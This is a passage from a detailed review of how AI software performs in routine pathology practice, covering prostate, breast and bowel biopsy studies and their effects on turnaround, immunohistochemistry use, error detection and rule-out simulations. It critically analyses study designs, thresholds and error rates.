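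Deman and colleagues attribute the early rise to learning, but also note that the laboratory had more prostate specialists on site in the first quarter of 2023 than at any other time in the study. Nobody was using AI in 2023, yet turnaround was more than 10 hours shorter in that quarter than in the rest of the year, so staffing may matter as much as the software. The later fall is better evidence than the early rise because neither of the periods compared had the extra specialists. But the program also filled in part of the report and sent it to the laboratory's system, so some of the gain may have come from easier reporting rather than the image analysis.

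Eloy and colleagues found in their 2025 follow-up from Porto that reporting time fell from 72 to 48 hours, counting only working days. They compared biopsies from 25 patients, reported without AI from March 2021 to April 2023, with biopsies from 30 patients, reported with AI over the following year. All 55 patients had cancer and later had their prostate removed, so the result does not cover benign biopsies. The groups are small, and any other changes in the laboratory after April 2023 could have contributed.

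Patients in the AI group also had surgery a median of 13 days sooner, but this difference could be due to chance, and the timing of surgery also depends on the availability of operating rooms and staff. Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, mapped 2,892 publications and placed prostate pathology among the uses of AI closest to supervised introduction in hospitals. They also caution that gains in efficiency do not prove a benefit to patients.

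### Fewer requests for immunohistochemistry

IHC use fell more consistently than turnaround time. The share of cases with at least one IHC request fell from 38.9% to 24.1% at site A, from 25.7% to 14.0% at site B and from 40.0% to 20.7% at site C. All three differences remained significant after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. This adjustment matters because pathologists order IHC far more often for ASAP. Requests for a second opinion also fell at site A, from 8.3% to 5.7% of cases, but this could be due to chance. The researchers could not make that comparison at the other two sites.

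In Antwerp, the average number of IHC slides per case fell from 2.89 to 2.13 after the first quarter. Deman and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about a third, but their figures give 26%. The number had already fallen by 24% in the first quarter, but turnaround rose in that quarter, so ordering fewer stains did not guarantee faster reports.

Two trials at University Medical Center Utrecht used immunohistochemistry (IHC) use as their main outcome. One of them, CONFIDENT P, tested Paige Prostate Detect on biopsies from 82 patients. The researchers assigned the biopsies biweekly to be read with or without AI. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk of IHC use per patient found to have cancer was 45% lower with AI. Because both groups ran over the same months,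 other changes over time are less likely to explain the difference than in a comparison of one year with the next.

However, the two groups also followed different rules for ordering IHC. Pathologists had it for every biopsy when they worked without AI, but with AI they ordered it for every slide that looked negative and otherwise only when they needed it. Pathologists without AI could also have skipped IHC for obvious cancers, which would have saved some of the same slides. The 45% reduction therefore overstates what a hospital could expect if it already orders IHC selectively.

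CONFIDENT B, the trial on sentinel lymph nodes, is easier to interpret because pathologists in both groups routinely used IHC only on nodes that looked negative on H&E. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* covers 190 specimens, 100 of them read with AI. The adjusted risk of IHC use was 32% lower with AI (confidence interval 12% to 65%). Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI* reports that the reduction was in nodes that contained cancer. Pathologists who spotted a deposit on H&E no longer needed IHC.

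Neither trial tested whether a pathologist could safely omit IHC when a slide looked negative. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* examined this by simulation on old cases.

### Cancers that the comparisons could miss

Using fewer stains is an improvement only if pathologists still find the cancers. In Articulate Pro, the proportions of benign, ASAP and cancer cases did not differ significantly between phases 1 and 4, and neither did the pattern of grades. A large shift in diagnosis is therefore unlikely, but this comparison would not reveal a few missed cancers. Missing five cancers among the 336 phase 4 cases at site A would have lowered the share of cancers by only 1.5 percentage points, well within the normal variation between groups of patients.

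The reference standard could also hide errors. The researchers judged the software against the final report, which a pathologist had written after seeing the AI output. If the output led the pathologist to accept a mistake, the study would have counted that mistake as correct. A cancer missed by both, for example, counted as a correct benign result. The problem is greatest in phase 4, because the pathologists could see the output from the start and did not have to send disagreements for adjudication.

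Phase 3 is more informative because the pathologist gave an answer first. The software passed 54 cases at sites A and B without flagging anything. Of these, 43 were benign, nine were ASAP and two were cancer. The NPV was therefore only about 80%, partly because 83% of the cases in this phase were cancer or ASAP. The two cancers were 0.7% of the 293 in that phase, and the pathologists found both. In phase 4, the software passed 120 cases across the three sites, of which 114 were benign and six were ASAP.

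ASAP accounted for 15 of the 17 known false negatives. The software's developers did not train it to recognise ASAP as a separate category. Pathologists also lack clear criteria for the diagnosis, and the share of cases they called ASAP ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% across sites and phases. Some of the 15 may therefore reflect disagreement about a doubtful focus more than a software failure. Missing ASAP can still matter, because the finding may lead to closer follow-up or another biopsy.

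These figures count whole cases, so they leave out any cancerous slide that the software missed in a case it had flagged elsewhere.

The Utrecht trials had a better safeguard against errors shared by the pathologist and the software. Every slide that looked negative on H&E went for IHC, with or without AI. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, an earlier account of the Utrecht programme, explains that such staining is valuable as a reference standard because it can reveal a cancer that both the pathologist and the software missed. Articulate Pro's final reports could not reveal such a cancer. But the Utrecht trials were much smaller, and their conclusion that AI is safe applies to a laboratory that keeps staining its negative slides.

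### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists in Articulate Pro answered the survey at the end of the study. All eight felt confident using the AI and would use it if it were available, seven for every prostate biopsy and one for most of them. Six thought it could save time, but three worried that its Gleason output might influence their own grading. Five found that output easy to interpret and two did not.

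They ranked the software as most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing. All eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. But in phase 3, about one in five unflagged cases turned out to be ASAP or cancer, though most of the disagreement was over ASAP. The paper warns that pathologists could come to rely on the software too much, and recommends that they continue to examine all the tissue on every slide. Doing so would limit the time they could save on benign cases.

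Opinions also didn't match the measured effect on IHC. Requests had fallen at every site, but only one of the eight respondents agreed that AI might reduce them, and six were neutral. Their belief that AI could save time may be no more reliable. The respondents were mostly experienced and had chosen to take part because they were interested in AI, so other pathologists may be less enthusiastic.

At least two of the Articulate Pro hospitals nevertheless adopted the software for routine use after the studies, and UMC Utrecht reports that its pathologists now use AI as standard in breast cancer cases.

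### Costs

The published savings come mostly from using fewer stains. Flach and colleagues put the saving in CONFIDENT P at €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. The saving in CONFIDENT B was about €3,000. A hospital would have to weigh these savings against the cost of the software, the computing and the staff time for installation.

At Utrecht's price of €50 per slide, Antwerp's reduction of 0.76 IHC slides per case would save a laboratory roughly €38 per case, or about €19,000 a year for 500 cases. Whether the laboratory keeps that money depends on how it is funded. Belgian health insurers reimburse IHC but not AI, according to Deman and colleagues, so the insurer may save on stains while the laboratory pays for the software.

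Articulate Pro's researchers have commissioned a cost-effectiveness analysis from the York Health Economics Consortium and plan to publish it separately. In their paper, they estimate that cutting turnaround by a day could spare NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting. This assumes up to 100,000 biopsies a year and that every hospital would save about as much time as site A did. The estimate is closer to a best case than a forecast, because turnaround did not change significantly at the other two sites.

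### Whether anyone measured pathologists' hours

Articulate Pro came closest to measuring working time across whole cases. Its entry in ISRCTN's public register of clinical studies, *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists planned outcomes that include staffing, workloads and the time pathologists needed to review cases. The researchers also built timers into the study's database. Their paper reports that pathologists' activity on cases fell at site A, especially for ASAP and complex cases, and that the data from sites B and C were harder to interpret. It plots these data in a supplement but does not give an average number of hours saved.

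The Utrecht researchers timed pathologists reading slides during live work. In CONFIDENT P, the median was 139 seconds per H&E slide with AI and 112 seconds without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the 22% saving in the Porto experiment, which used the same company's software. Pathologists in the group without AI had IHC for every biopsy, which may have let them spend less time on the H&E slides. The large saving in CONFIDENT B is based mostly on one pathologist's timings.

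The Antwerp study and the Porto follow-up measured turnaround but did not time the pathologists. None of these live studies gives pathologists' total working hours before and after their hospital adopted AI, or shows whether the pathologists reported more cases in the same hours.

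## AI checks on cases that pathologists have already read

Articulate Pro used AI second reads for one phase of its study, but some laboratories have used them for months or years as quality control. The software checks the pathologist's diagnosis and sends back cases where the two differ, which adds to human review instead of reducing it as rule-out does. The corrections also give an estimate of how often unaided pathologists miss disease.

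Without software, a second pathologist has to re-read the slides, which limits how many cases a laboratory can check. In *Validation and three years of clinical experience in using an artificial intelligence*, Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues (2024) say that laboratories usually check 1% to 10% of cases.

### Daily checks on stomach and bowel biopsies

The Seegene Medical Foundation in Seoul, which reports biopsies for about 400 clinics and hospitals, tried a system called SeeDP for three months in late 2021. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe the trial in *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation*. Four pathologists read stomach and bowel biopsies under the microscope and signed them out as usual. The laboratory then scanned the slides, and an AI model classed each one as malignant, dysplasia (abnormal growth that can precede cancer)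 or negative. SeeDP sorted the pathologists' written diagnoses into the same classes by searching for keywords such as "carcinoma" and "adenoma". By the next day, pathologists could open a list with disagreements between the model and the pathologists at the top.

The laboratory ran the software last because its pathologists read each slide as soon as it is ready, and scanning the slides first would have delayed the reports. Ko and colleagues were also concerned that pathologists who saw the AI output first might come to depend on it.

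The models checked 26,080 slides and matched the pathologist's classification on 90.3% of them, which implies roughly 2,500 disagreements. Pathologists reviewed 814 slides and corrected eight errors in seven patients. They made the corrections within 3.4 days on average, before the patients received their results. Because there were about three times as many disagreements as reviewed slides, the laboratory may have missed other errors.

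Two of the seven patients had rectal cancer. Each slide held several pieces of tissue, and the pathologist had overlooked the cancerous piece because it was outside the microscope's field of view. The pathologist had reported inflammation in one of these patients and a low-grade adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in the other. A third patient had an adenoma that the pathologist had overlooked in the same way. A fourth had abnormal stomach glands that were hard to interpret, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis only after examining deeper sections of the tissue and getting a colleague's opinion.

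The other three patients had clerical errors in their reports. One report left out the diagnosis of an adenoma, another included an adenoma that wasn't there, and the third swapped the results of two specimens. Only one of the seven patients therefore had a lesion that was difficult to diagnose. Experienced pathologists can still skip a piece of tissue or type the wrong line, so such a check could be useful even in a laboratory full of specialists.

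SeeDP could not find a pathologist's error if it had made the same one. It also missed cases of some diseases because the developers had left those diseases out of its training. Its models classed 11 of 16 neuroendocrine tumours, which arise from hormone-producing cells, as negative. If a pathologist had also missed one of those 11, SeeDP would not have flagged a disagreement.

### Three years of prostate alerts in Puerto Rico

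CorePlus, an independent laboratory in Puerto Rico, used Ibex's Galen Prostate as a second read from June 2020 to May 2023. The program derives from an algorithm that Pantanowitz, Quiroga-Garza and colleagues (2020) presented in *An artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate cancer diagnosis in whole slide images*. It checked all 9,267 cases before sign-out and raised an alert if it found possible cancer in a case the pathologist had called benign, or if a case of ASAP or Grade Group 1 cancer appeared to need a higher grade.

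| First diagnosis | Benign | ASAP or Grade Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,385 | 1,984 |
| Cases with an alert | 1,733 (39.5%) | 380 (19.2%) |
| Cases with a revised diagnosis | 136 (3.1%) | 24 (1.2%) |
| Alerted cases per revision | 13 | 16 |

The figure of 136 comes from a table in the paper, while the text gives 128. The paper does not report how many of these cases were cancer and how many were ASAP, so the number of missed cancers is uncertain. The pathologist assigned to each case decided whether to accept the alert, sometimes after consulting a colleague. Some may have kept a wrong diagnosis and others may have accepted a wrong alert, so an independent panel could have reached a different total.

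The program raised alerts on 40% of benign cases, though it flagged only 5.7% of their slides, because a benign case had 13 slides on average and one flagged slide was enough to send the case back. If false alarms had occurred independently across slides, about 53% of benign cases would have had an alert. The actual rate was lower, as would be expected if false alarms cluster in the same patients. In the laboratory's earlier validation, causes of false alarms included shrunken glands, inflammation and tissue from the seminal vesicles, all of which can resemble cancer.

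Santa-Rosario and colleagues did not measure how long pathologists spent on false alerts. If rechecking each of the 3,239 flagged slides from benign cases took a hypothetical two minutes, the total would be 108 hours over three years, or about 48 minutes for each revised diagnosis. Any extra stains or second opinions would add to that. Many laboratories would probably accept this extra work to catch a missed cancer.

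Pathologists revised 3.6% of benign diagnoses in the first year and 2.4% in the third. They may have learned from the alerts and missed less, or become quicker to dismiss the alerts. The proportion of all cases revised also varied between pathologists, from 0.75% to 3.5%. Two of the paper's authors own shares in Ibex, which stands to benefit from a high number of corrections.

CorePlus has since moved towards using AI during the first reading, as Ibex Medical Analytics announced in *CorePlus shows success with real world utilization of Ibex's AI platform* (2023). In *CorePlus and Ibex Expand Partnership with Clinical Deployment of AI-Powered Diagnostics*, Goodpaster (2026) reports that the laboratory has run more than 250,000 AI analyses and has started using an Ibex program for TURP tissue. Once pathologists see the AI output while making a diagnosis, the laboratory can no longer use the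 alerts to estimate how often they would have made mistakes without it.

### Breast biopsies at Maccabi

Maccabi Healthcare Services in Israel began using an Ibex program as a second read for breast biopsies in December 2019. Sandbank, Bataillon and colleagues (2022) report the results from March 2020 to June 2021 in *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm*. The program checked 5,954 cases. Among those that pathologists had first called benign, it raised alerts for invasive cancer in 272 and for earlier, non-invasive disease in 237. It also raised alerts for invasive cancer in 81 cases where pathologists had diagnosed only non-invasive disease.

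At most 11% of the benign cases had an alert, far fewer than at CorePlus. Breast cases averaged two slides each, so there were fewer chances for a false alarm. Three-quarters of the alerts needed no change to the diagnosis. The rest, around 150 alerts, led pathologists to order more sections or stains, which also made more work for the laboratory's technicians.

Sandbank and colleagues describe the added work as very small but give no timings. They describe four corrected diagnoses but do not give the total number. Two patients first diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts, turned out to have invasive cancer. In the other two, the diagnosis changed from benign to atypical ductal hyperplasia, a growth that raises the risk of later cancer. These corrections could affect treatment or follow-up, but none of the four was an invasive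 cancer that a pathologist had called benign. Several of the authors worked for Ibex.

### How often unaided pathologists are wrong

The most direct way to measure human error is for a second pathologist to re-read cases without knowing the first diagnosis. The Seoul laboratory did this every month with a random sample of stomach and bowel slides. Over three years, reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis on 18 of 5,789 slides. Sixteen disagreements were mild, two were moderate, and none led to a revised report.

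Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. The SeeDP trial revealed four lesions that pathologists had overlooked or misread, about one in every 6,500 slides. A random review of 161 slides a month would find one such error about every 40 months. During the trial, pathologists reading follow-up biopsies also discovered, too late for a correction to help, that four patients' biopsies from 6 to 16 months earlier had been false negatives.

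In January 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Ibex's Galen Second Read for rechecking prostate cases that a pathologist has called benign. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) reports that studies for an Ibex clearance found missed cancers in 13% of consecutive patients whose first diagnosis was benign. That rate is about four times the rate of revised diagnoses at CorePlus.

| Source | What counted as an error | Rate |
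|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, random review | Any disagreement with the first diagnosis | 18 of 5,789 slides (0.31%) |
| Ko and colleagues, SeeDP | An error corrected after an AI check | 8 in 26,080 slides (0.03%) |
| Santa-Rosario and colleagues | A benign diagnosis revised after an alert | 136 of 4,385 cases (3.1%) |
| CAP Today | A cancer missed in a patient first called benign | 13% of patients |
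| Sandbank and colleagues, validation | An invasive cancer that one of two pathologists called benign | 4 of 156 cancers (2.6%) |

The last row comes from a test in which two pathologists each assessed 436 breast biopsies. They disagreed on 58 (13.3%), but in only four of those cases, one saw invasive cancer and the other saw benign tissue. Most of the other disagreements were about how to classify an abnormality. The researchers had added rare and difficult cancers to the sample, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Sandbank and colleagues also cite a study in which pathologists agreed on about 75% of breast biopsies, but on as few as 48% of some non-invasive abnormalities.

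In the prostate, too, pathologists disagree over grade far more often than they miss cancer. They agreed completely on only 72% of grades in the central review mentioned earlier, whereas published estimates of missed cancer range from 1% to 10%, according to Santa-Rosario and colleagues. Grading disagreements and missed cancers should be counted separately, because combining them would make pathologists look far less reliable at finding cancer than they are.

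### Comparing software with pathologists

Judging an AI error rate requires knowing how pathologists would do on the same cases. If software misses 1% of cancers, it is better at finding them than pathologists who miss 3%, but it misses five times as many as pathologists who miss 0.2%. Requiring software to make no errors would hold it to a standard that pathologists don't meet either.

Comparing published percentages can be misleading because they often have different denominators. The 3.1% at CorePlus is a share of benign diagnoses, not of cancers, so, like NPV, it depends on how common the disease is. Before the Articulate Pro study began, the share of malignant diagnoses at its three hospitals ranged from 55% to 76%, according to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*. Pathologists who missed 3% of cancers and made no other errors would be wrong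 in 3.5% of their benign diagnoses at the lower end of that range and 8.7% at the upper end. With the same miss rate, the figure would be 0.3% if only 10% of patients had cancer.

Case mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.1% and 13%. At CorePlus, the 136 revised cases were about 2.7% of all abnormal cases. At that miss rate, 13% of benign diagnoses would be wrong only if about 85% of patients had an abnormality. The studies probably also differed in how they defined a missed cancer or in how hard they looked for one.

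The definition of an error can by itself greatly change the measured rate. In Seoul, random review gave a rate ten times that from SeeDP for the same kinds of biopsy in the same laboratory. Random reviewers counted mild disagreements, whereas the SeeDP figure includes only errors that led to a correction, some of them clerical. The software-based estimates also leave out cancers that both the pathologist and the software missed, and those for which the pathologist wrongly rejected an alert. Pathologists can also change their first diagnosis because they know a check will follow, as one did in Articulate Pro.

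Second-read studies mainly count the cases of disease that software catches after a pathologist has missed them. To judge whether software could safely rule out disease without a pathologist's review, researchers need to know how many cases it misses that a pathologist would have caught. Santa-Rosario and colleagues do not give that number for CorePlus's three years of routine use. In their smaller validation, the software missed cancer on nine slides, including one of Grade Group 4, but detected cancer in every case that had it.

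In a study by Ko and colleagues, the software classed none of the 92 slides with a diagnosis of carcinoma as negative, whereas pathologists had initially missed cancer in two patients. But it classed 542 of 4,465 slides with low-grade bowel adenomas as negative, and pathologists had found all of those. Ko and colleagues suggest that software like theirs could eventually remove the need for a pathologist to inspect negative cases. With these models, that would have left hundreds of slides with adenomas unread.

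## Simulations of leaving slides unread

Researchers can estimate the consequences of leaving slides unread, without risk to patients, by using archived slides that pathologists have already diagnosed. They run the software on the slides, choose a threshold and treat every slide scoring below it as unread. Then they count those slides and check how many contained disease.

These simulations normally use the archived diagnosis as the reference standard, so their count of missed disease leaves out any that the original pathologist also missed. The results don't guide patient care, and the simulations don't measure how long pathologists take, which might be longer per slide if every slide left to them were difficult.

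### Normal biopsies of the large bowel

Using AI to rule out normal slides saves pathologists the most work where many samples are normal. Graham, Minhas and colleagues (2023), in *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning*, estimate that pathologists report about a third of large-bowel biopsies as normal. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of requests to NHS pathology laboratories. A program that removes the normal ones has to recognise much more than cancer, because an inflamed bowel without a tumour is still abnormal.

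Unlike the tile-based classifiers described earlier, their program, IGUANA, first outlines the glands, the hollow spaces inside them and the cell nuclei. For each gland it calculates 25 features, such as the gland's size, the regularity of its shape and the density of inflammatory cells around it. It links neighbouring glands to form a graph, a set of points joined by lines. A neural network combines the features across the graph into one score for the slide. Pathologists helped choose the features, so they can check which glands raised the score and why.

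Graham and colleagues developed IGUANA on 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients in Coventry and Warwickshire. They trained it on two-thirds of the slides and tested it on the other third, rotating the thirds so that each slide was used for testing once. They then tested it on 1,537 slides from two other NHS trusts and a Portuguese laboratory. IGUANA scored a randomly chosen abnormal slide higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 98% of the time in the first test and 97% in the second.

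On the external slides, average specificity was 75% at 97% sensitivity, 67% at 98% and 55% at 99%. It fell because a few abnormal slides look almost normal. Graham and colleagues consider 99% sensitivity a reasonable target. They point out that pathologists often disagree about mild inflammation, and that British guidelines set the same figure for screening breast biopsies.

Mild inflammation accounted for many of IGUANA's misses. The program also missed 46% of slides with collagenous colitis and 29% of those with lymphocytic colitis, two forms of chronic inflammation. (The paper calls these false positive rates, but they come from its analysis of false negatives.) Pathologists recognise collagenous colitis by a thickened band of collagen under the bowel's surface, which IGUANA does not measure. Few slides had the disease, so these misses barely affected the overall sensitivity. Judging the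 harm they could cause requires a clinical review.

Some of IGUANA's apparent errors were mistakes in the archived diagnoses. Graham and colleagues re-examined the six "normal" slides with the highest scores and found that IGUANA had correctly flagged all six, which showed inflammation or a hyperplastic polyp, a usually harmless growth. But rechecking only high-scoring slides can improve IGUANA's measured results but cannot worsen them. Finding disease that both the program and the original pathologist missed would require rereading low-scoring slides labelled normal.

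### From normal slides to all slides

The abstract of the IGUANA paper gives the saving as about 55% of normal slides. A laboratory would want to know the share of all slides. For *N* slides, of which a share *p* are abnormal:

missed = *N* × *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

unread = *N* × (1 − *p*) × specificity + missed

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 slides and 65.5% are abnormal, close to the two-thirds implied by Graham and colleagues' estimate. With 99% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the software classifies as normal 1,898 of the 3,450 normal slides and 66 of the 6,550 abnormal ones. About 1,963 slides go unread, which is only about 20% of the total even though it includes 55% of the normal slides.

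| Abnormal share | Slides unread, of 10,000 | Abnormal slides among them | Abnormal per 1,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,960 | 10 | 2 |
| 40% | 3,340 | 40 | 12 |
| 65.5% | 1,963 | 66 | 33 |
| 84% | 964 | 84 | 87 |

The same program is less useful and less safe in a laboratory that receives more abnormal samples. Each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of abnormal slides reduces the number left unread by 540 and adds 10 misses. Rule-out is therefore better suited to screening programmes and other settings where most samples are normal than to referral centres.

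The results from the four sites show the effect of the abnormal share, though the program's accuracy also varied between them.

| Source of slides | Slides | Abnormal | Unread at 99% sensitivity | Unread at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry and Warwickshire | 5,054 | 42% | 32% | 44% |
| South Warwickshire | 257 | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 148 | 61% | 17% | 30% |
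| IMP Diagnostics, Portugal | 1,132 | 84% | 13% | 19% |

The average of 55% does not show how much laboratories differed in both specificity and saving. Working backwards through the formulas gives a specificity at 99% sensitivity of about 76% in the Portuguese laboratory and 42% in East Suffolk and North Essex. The Portuguese laboratory still had the smallest saving, because it had so few normal slides to remove.

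Accepting a lower sensitivity leaves more slides unread, but a larger share of the unread slides are abnormal. In the example with 65.5% abnormal slides, moving to 97% sensitivity and 75% specificity leaves another 821 slides unread, of which 131 (roughly one in six) are abnormal.

Graham and colleagues describe the 32% reduction at Coventry as a time saving, although they counted slides and did not measure reading time. If a normal slide took half as long to read as an abnormal one, leaving 20% of slides unread in the worked example would save about 12% of reading time. The saving could be smaller, since benign slides in the Porto experiment took less than half as long to read as slides with cancer.

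The number of whole cases removed would also be smaller than the slide counts suggest, because the Coventry patients averaged more than two slides each and a single flagged slide would return the case to a pathologist.

### Choosing the threshold

For each set of test slides, Graham and colleagues used the known diagnoses to find the threshold that gave IGUANA 99% sensitivity, then measured its specificity at that threshold. A hospital using the software on new patients would have to take its threshold from earlier slides, so the sensitivity could turn out higher or lower than 99%.

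Choosing a threshold on the test data makes the result look better than it is, because the threshold is fitted to chance features of those slides. A team that places its threshold just below the lowest-scoring of 100 abnormal slides can report 100% sensitivity. But if the next 100 abnormal slides come from the same population, there is an even chance that at least one will score lower, and on average the threshold will miss about one. The result may be worse if the new slides come from another hospital with different stains and scanners.

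Small test sets worsen the problem. East Suffolk and North Essex supplied only about 90 abnormal slides, so the threshold for 99% sensitivity there depended on the scores of one or two slides. A different score for a single slide could have noticeably changed the estimated saving.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases, fix it and then test it on another. Graham and colleagues did keep the external slides out of training, so their test of how well the scores separate normal from abnormal slides is sound. Their estimate of how many slides could go unread is less reliable, and they call for a larger validation before anyone uses the program in practice.

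### Leaving low-grade polyps unread

A newer program, POLARIS, would deliberately leave some abnormal slides unread. Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues trained it on 15,079 slides from 2,993 people in the British bowel cancer screening programme (*Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It places each slide in one of five classes of increasing risk, which the researchers grouped into two. Pathologists would not read slides of normal tissue or of tubular adenomas with low-grade dysplasia, a common type of polyp, but would read those of all other polyps.

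The design protects better than IGUANA's did against choosing a threshold that makes the results look too good. A protocol written in advance specified how to test a particular model on 10,842 images from Cheltenham General Hospital. The developers' project plan, *Polyp classification*, reserved polyps from Cheltenham for independent validation.

POLARIS sent 98.94% of polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer to a pathologist (95% confidence interval 96.92% to 99.78%), which is consistent with three misses among 283 such lesions. It had missed none on the slides used to tune it. A small drop is expected on slides that played no part in a program's development, and the tuning result was itself compatible with a miss rate of nearly 3%.

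High-grade lesions and cancers are only part of the group that needs review. The software passed 83.04% of the low-risk slides, and Julbo and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 86.65%. Balanced accuracy is normally the average of sensitivity and specificity, which implies a sensitivity of about 90% for the whole review group. Roughly one in ten of the polyps that the researchers wanted a pathologist to see would therefore have gone unread. Most of these were probably less dangerous than the three high-grade lesions or cancers, but their type could still affect when the patient needs another colonoscopy.

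The reduction in workload depends on the mix of polyps. In the podcast episode *POLARIS*, Zuraw says the tool can clear over 50% of a pathologist's routine work. By the formulas above, more than half of slides would go unread only if the group needing review made up less than about 45% of polyps, which is plausible in a screening programme.

Leaving adenomas unread also changes what the software has to do. When a program rules out disease on a slide, the report can record that there was none. The report on an adenoma has to name the polyp, and without a pathologist, the software would have to make that diagnosis. That would be closer to automated reporting than to ruling out disease.

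Studies also differ in what they count as a miss. Under POLARIS's two-group scoring, the 542 slides with low-grade adenomas that Ko and colleagues' software passed would count as correct. Comparing the two programs' miss rates would therefore mean little unless both used the same definition.

Julbo and colleagues also tested POLARIS on two different scanners, and it gave the same class in 97.93% of cases. This is good agreement, but the class still depended on the scanner in about one case in 48. Some of these changes may have been between neighbouring classes, with no effect on whether a pathologist saw the slide.

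Three pathologists who did not know the software's answers then reviewed the cases in which it differed most from the original diagnosis. Their consensus matched the software rather than the original diagnosis in 92.5% of these cases. This shows that the archive contained errors and that POLARIS could find them. The 92.5% figure may not hold for all disagreements, because the researchers chose the most extreme ones, and smaller disagreements are more likely to involve polyps that are hard to classify.

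### Omitting the confirming stain

Some proposals remove only part of the review. For prostate biopsies, a pathologist could still read every H&E slide but skip IHC when the software classifies the tissue as benign with high confidence.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* simulates this reduction on 510 slides from Norway, France and Switzerland. Pathologists had ordered immunohistochemistry (IHC) for all of them, so every slide was one that someone had found doubtful. The software read only the H&E images. The researchers assumed that a pathologist would order IHC only if the software's estimated probability of cancer was above a threshold.

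| Threshold | Norway: 234 slides, 105 with cancer | France: 112 slides, 46 with cancer | Switzerland: 164 slides, 99 with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 129 stains saved, 9 cancers missed | 66 saved, 3 missed | 64 saved, 10 missed |
| 0.20 | 120 saved, 5 missed | 60 saved, 0 missed | 61 saved, 7 missed |
| 0.10 | 119 saved, 5 missed | 59 saved, 0 missed | 55 saved, 4 missed |
| 0.01 | 104 saved, 0 missed | 47 saved, 0 missed | 34 saved, 0 missed |

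At the lowest threshold, the software would have avoided IHC on 44.4% of the slides that had it in Norway, 42.0% in France and 20.7% in Switzerland, without missing a cancer. Among the benign slides that had IHC, the figures were 81%, 71% and 52%.

The researchers fixed the study's design and choice of patients in advance, but they compared the thresholds on the test slides. The table shows how much that can matter. A laboratory that chose 0.20 because it missed nothing in France would have missed 7 of 99 cancers in Switzerland. Avoiding any misses in Norway would have required lowering the threshold to 0.01, which also missed nothing at the other two sites. The result at 0.01 therefore looks fairly robust, though no misses among 250 cancer slides is compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.5%.

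The threshold would not transfer to other software. The researchers also tested two programs built on general-purpose pathology models. At 0.01, both also missed no cancers, but one saved no stains in France and only 7 of 164 in Switzerland. A score of 0.01 may correspond to quite different levels of risk in different programs, so a laboratory would need to repeat the exercise for each product, and probably after each major update.

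Two pathologists re-examined the 22 cancers that the software missed at the 0.50 threshold. In 18, they saw at most a minimal Grade Group 1 cancer, and several would have remained doubtful even with IHC. Three others were high-grade cancers in crushed or folded tissue. The software gave all three a probability below 0.10, so a low score did not reliably rule out high-grade cancer.

Both pathologists recognised those three cancers from the H&E slides without knowing the software's answer. In practice, a pathologist could overrule the software and order the stain. This makes the proposal much safer than leaving the slide unread, provided that pathologists trust their own suspicions over a reassuring score. The simulation assumed that they would always follow the software, so its results for each threshold are the largest possible saving and the largest possible number of misses.

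A laboratory's overall reduction in staining also depends on how often it orders the stain. Pathologists had requested IHC for about 20% of all slides at the Norwegian hospital and 7% at the Swiss laboratory. At the 0.01 threshold, the Norwegian hospital would have ordered about nine fewer stains per 100 slides, and the Swiss laboratory between one and two fewer.

### Frozen sections during breast surgery

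During an operation, a surgeon may need to know within minutes whether a lump is malignant. The laboratory immediately freezes, cuts and stains a piece of the tissue, and a pathologist reads this frozen section. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* that the pathologist's review sometimes takes a third to a half of the waiting time. They tested whether their program, BRAVE, could report the clearly benign cases without that review.

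The researchers chose the threshold on 101 test cases from their own centre so that no malignant case would be ruled out and left unreviewed. It ruled out 68 of the 101. They then applied the same threshold to 1,994 archived cases from three other centres. It ruled out 1,062 of these with a negative predictive value of 98.9%, which means about 12 of the cases ruled out were malignant.

Xu and colleagues next ran BRAVE silently on new patients, with the same threshold and without anyone using its predictions in treatment. It ruled out 70.1% of negative cases, and the NPV was 97.3%, so about 27 in every 1,000 cases left unreviewed would have been malignant. (In one passage the paper gives the 70.1% as a share of all cases.) This is stronger evidence than a simulation on archived slides, because the researchers could not have fitted the threshold to patients who had not yet arrived.

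The fall from 100% to 98.9% and then 97.3% is unsurprising because the original threshold was based on so few cancers. If 68 of the 101 cases were benign, at most 33 were malignant, and finding all 33 is compatible with a true miss rate above 10%. The mix of patients may also have changed, but the software separated malignant from benign cases less well outside the first test set, so case mix is unlikely to explain all of the fall.

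A cancer missed in a frozen section can usually be caught a few days later, when a pathologist reads the ordinary paraffin sections made from the same tissue. The patient might then need a second operation. A hospital would need to know whether the software would cause more second operations than its own pathologists do.

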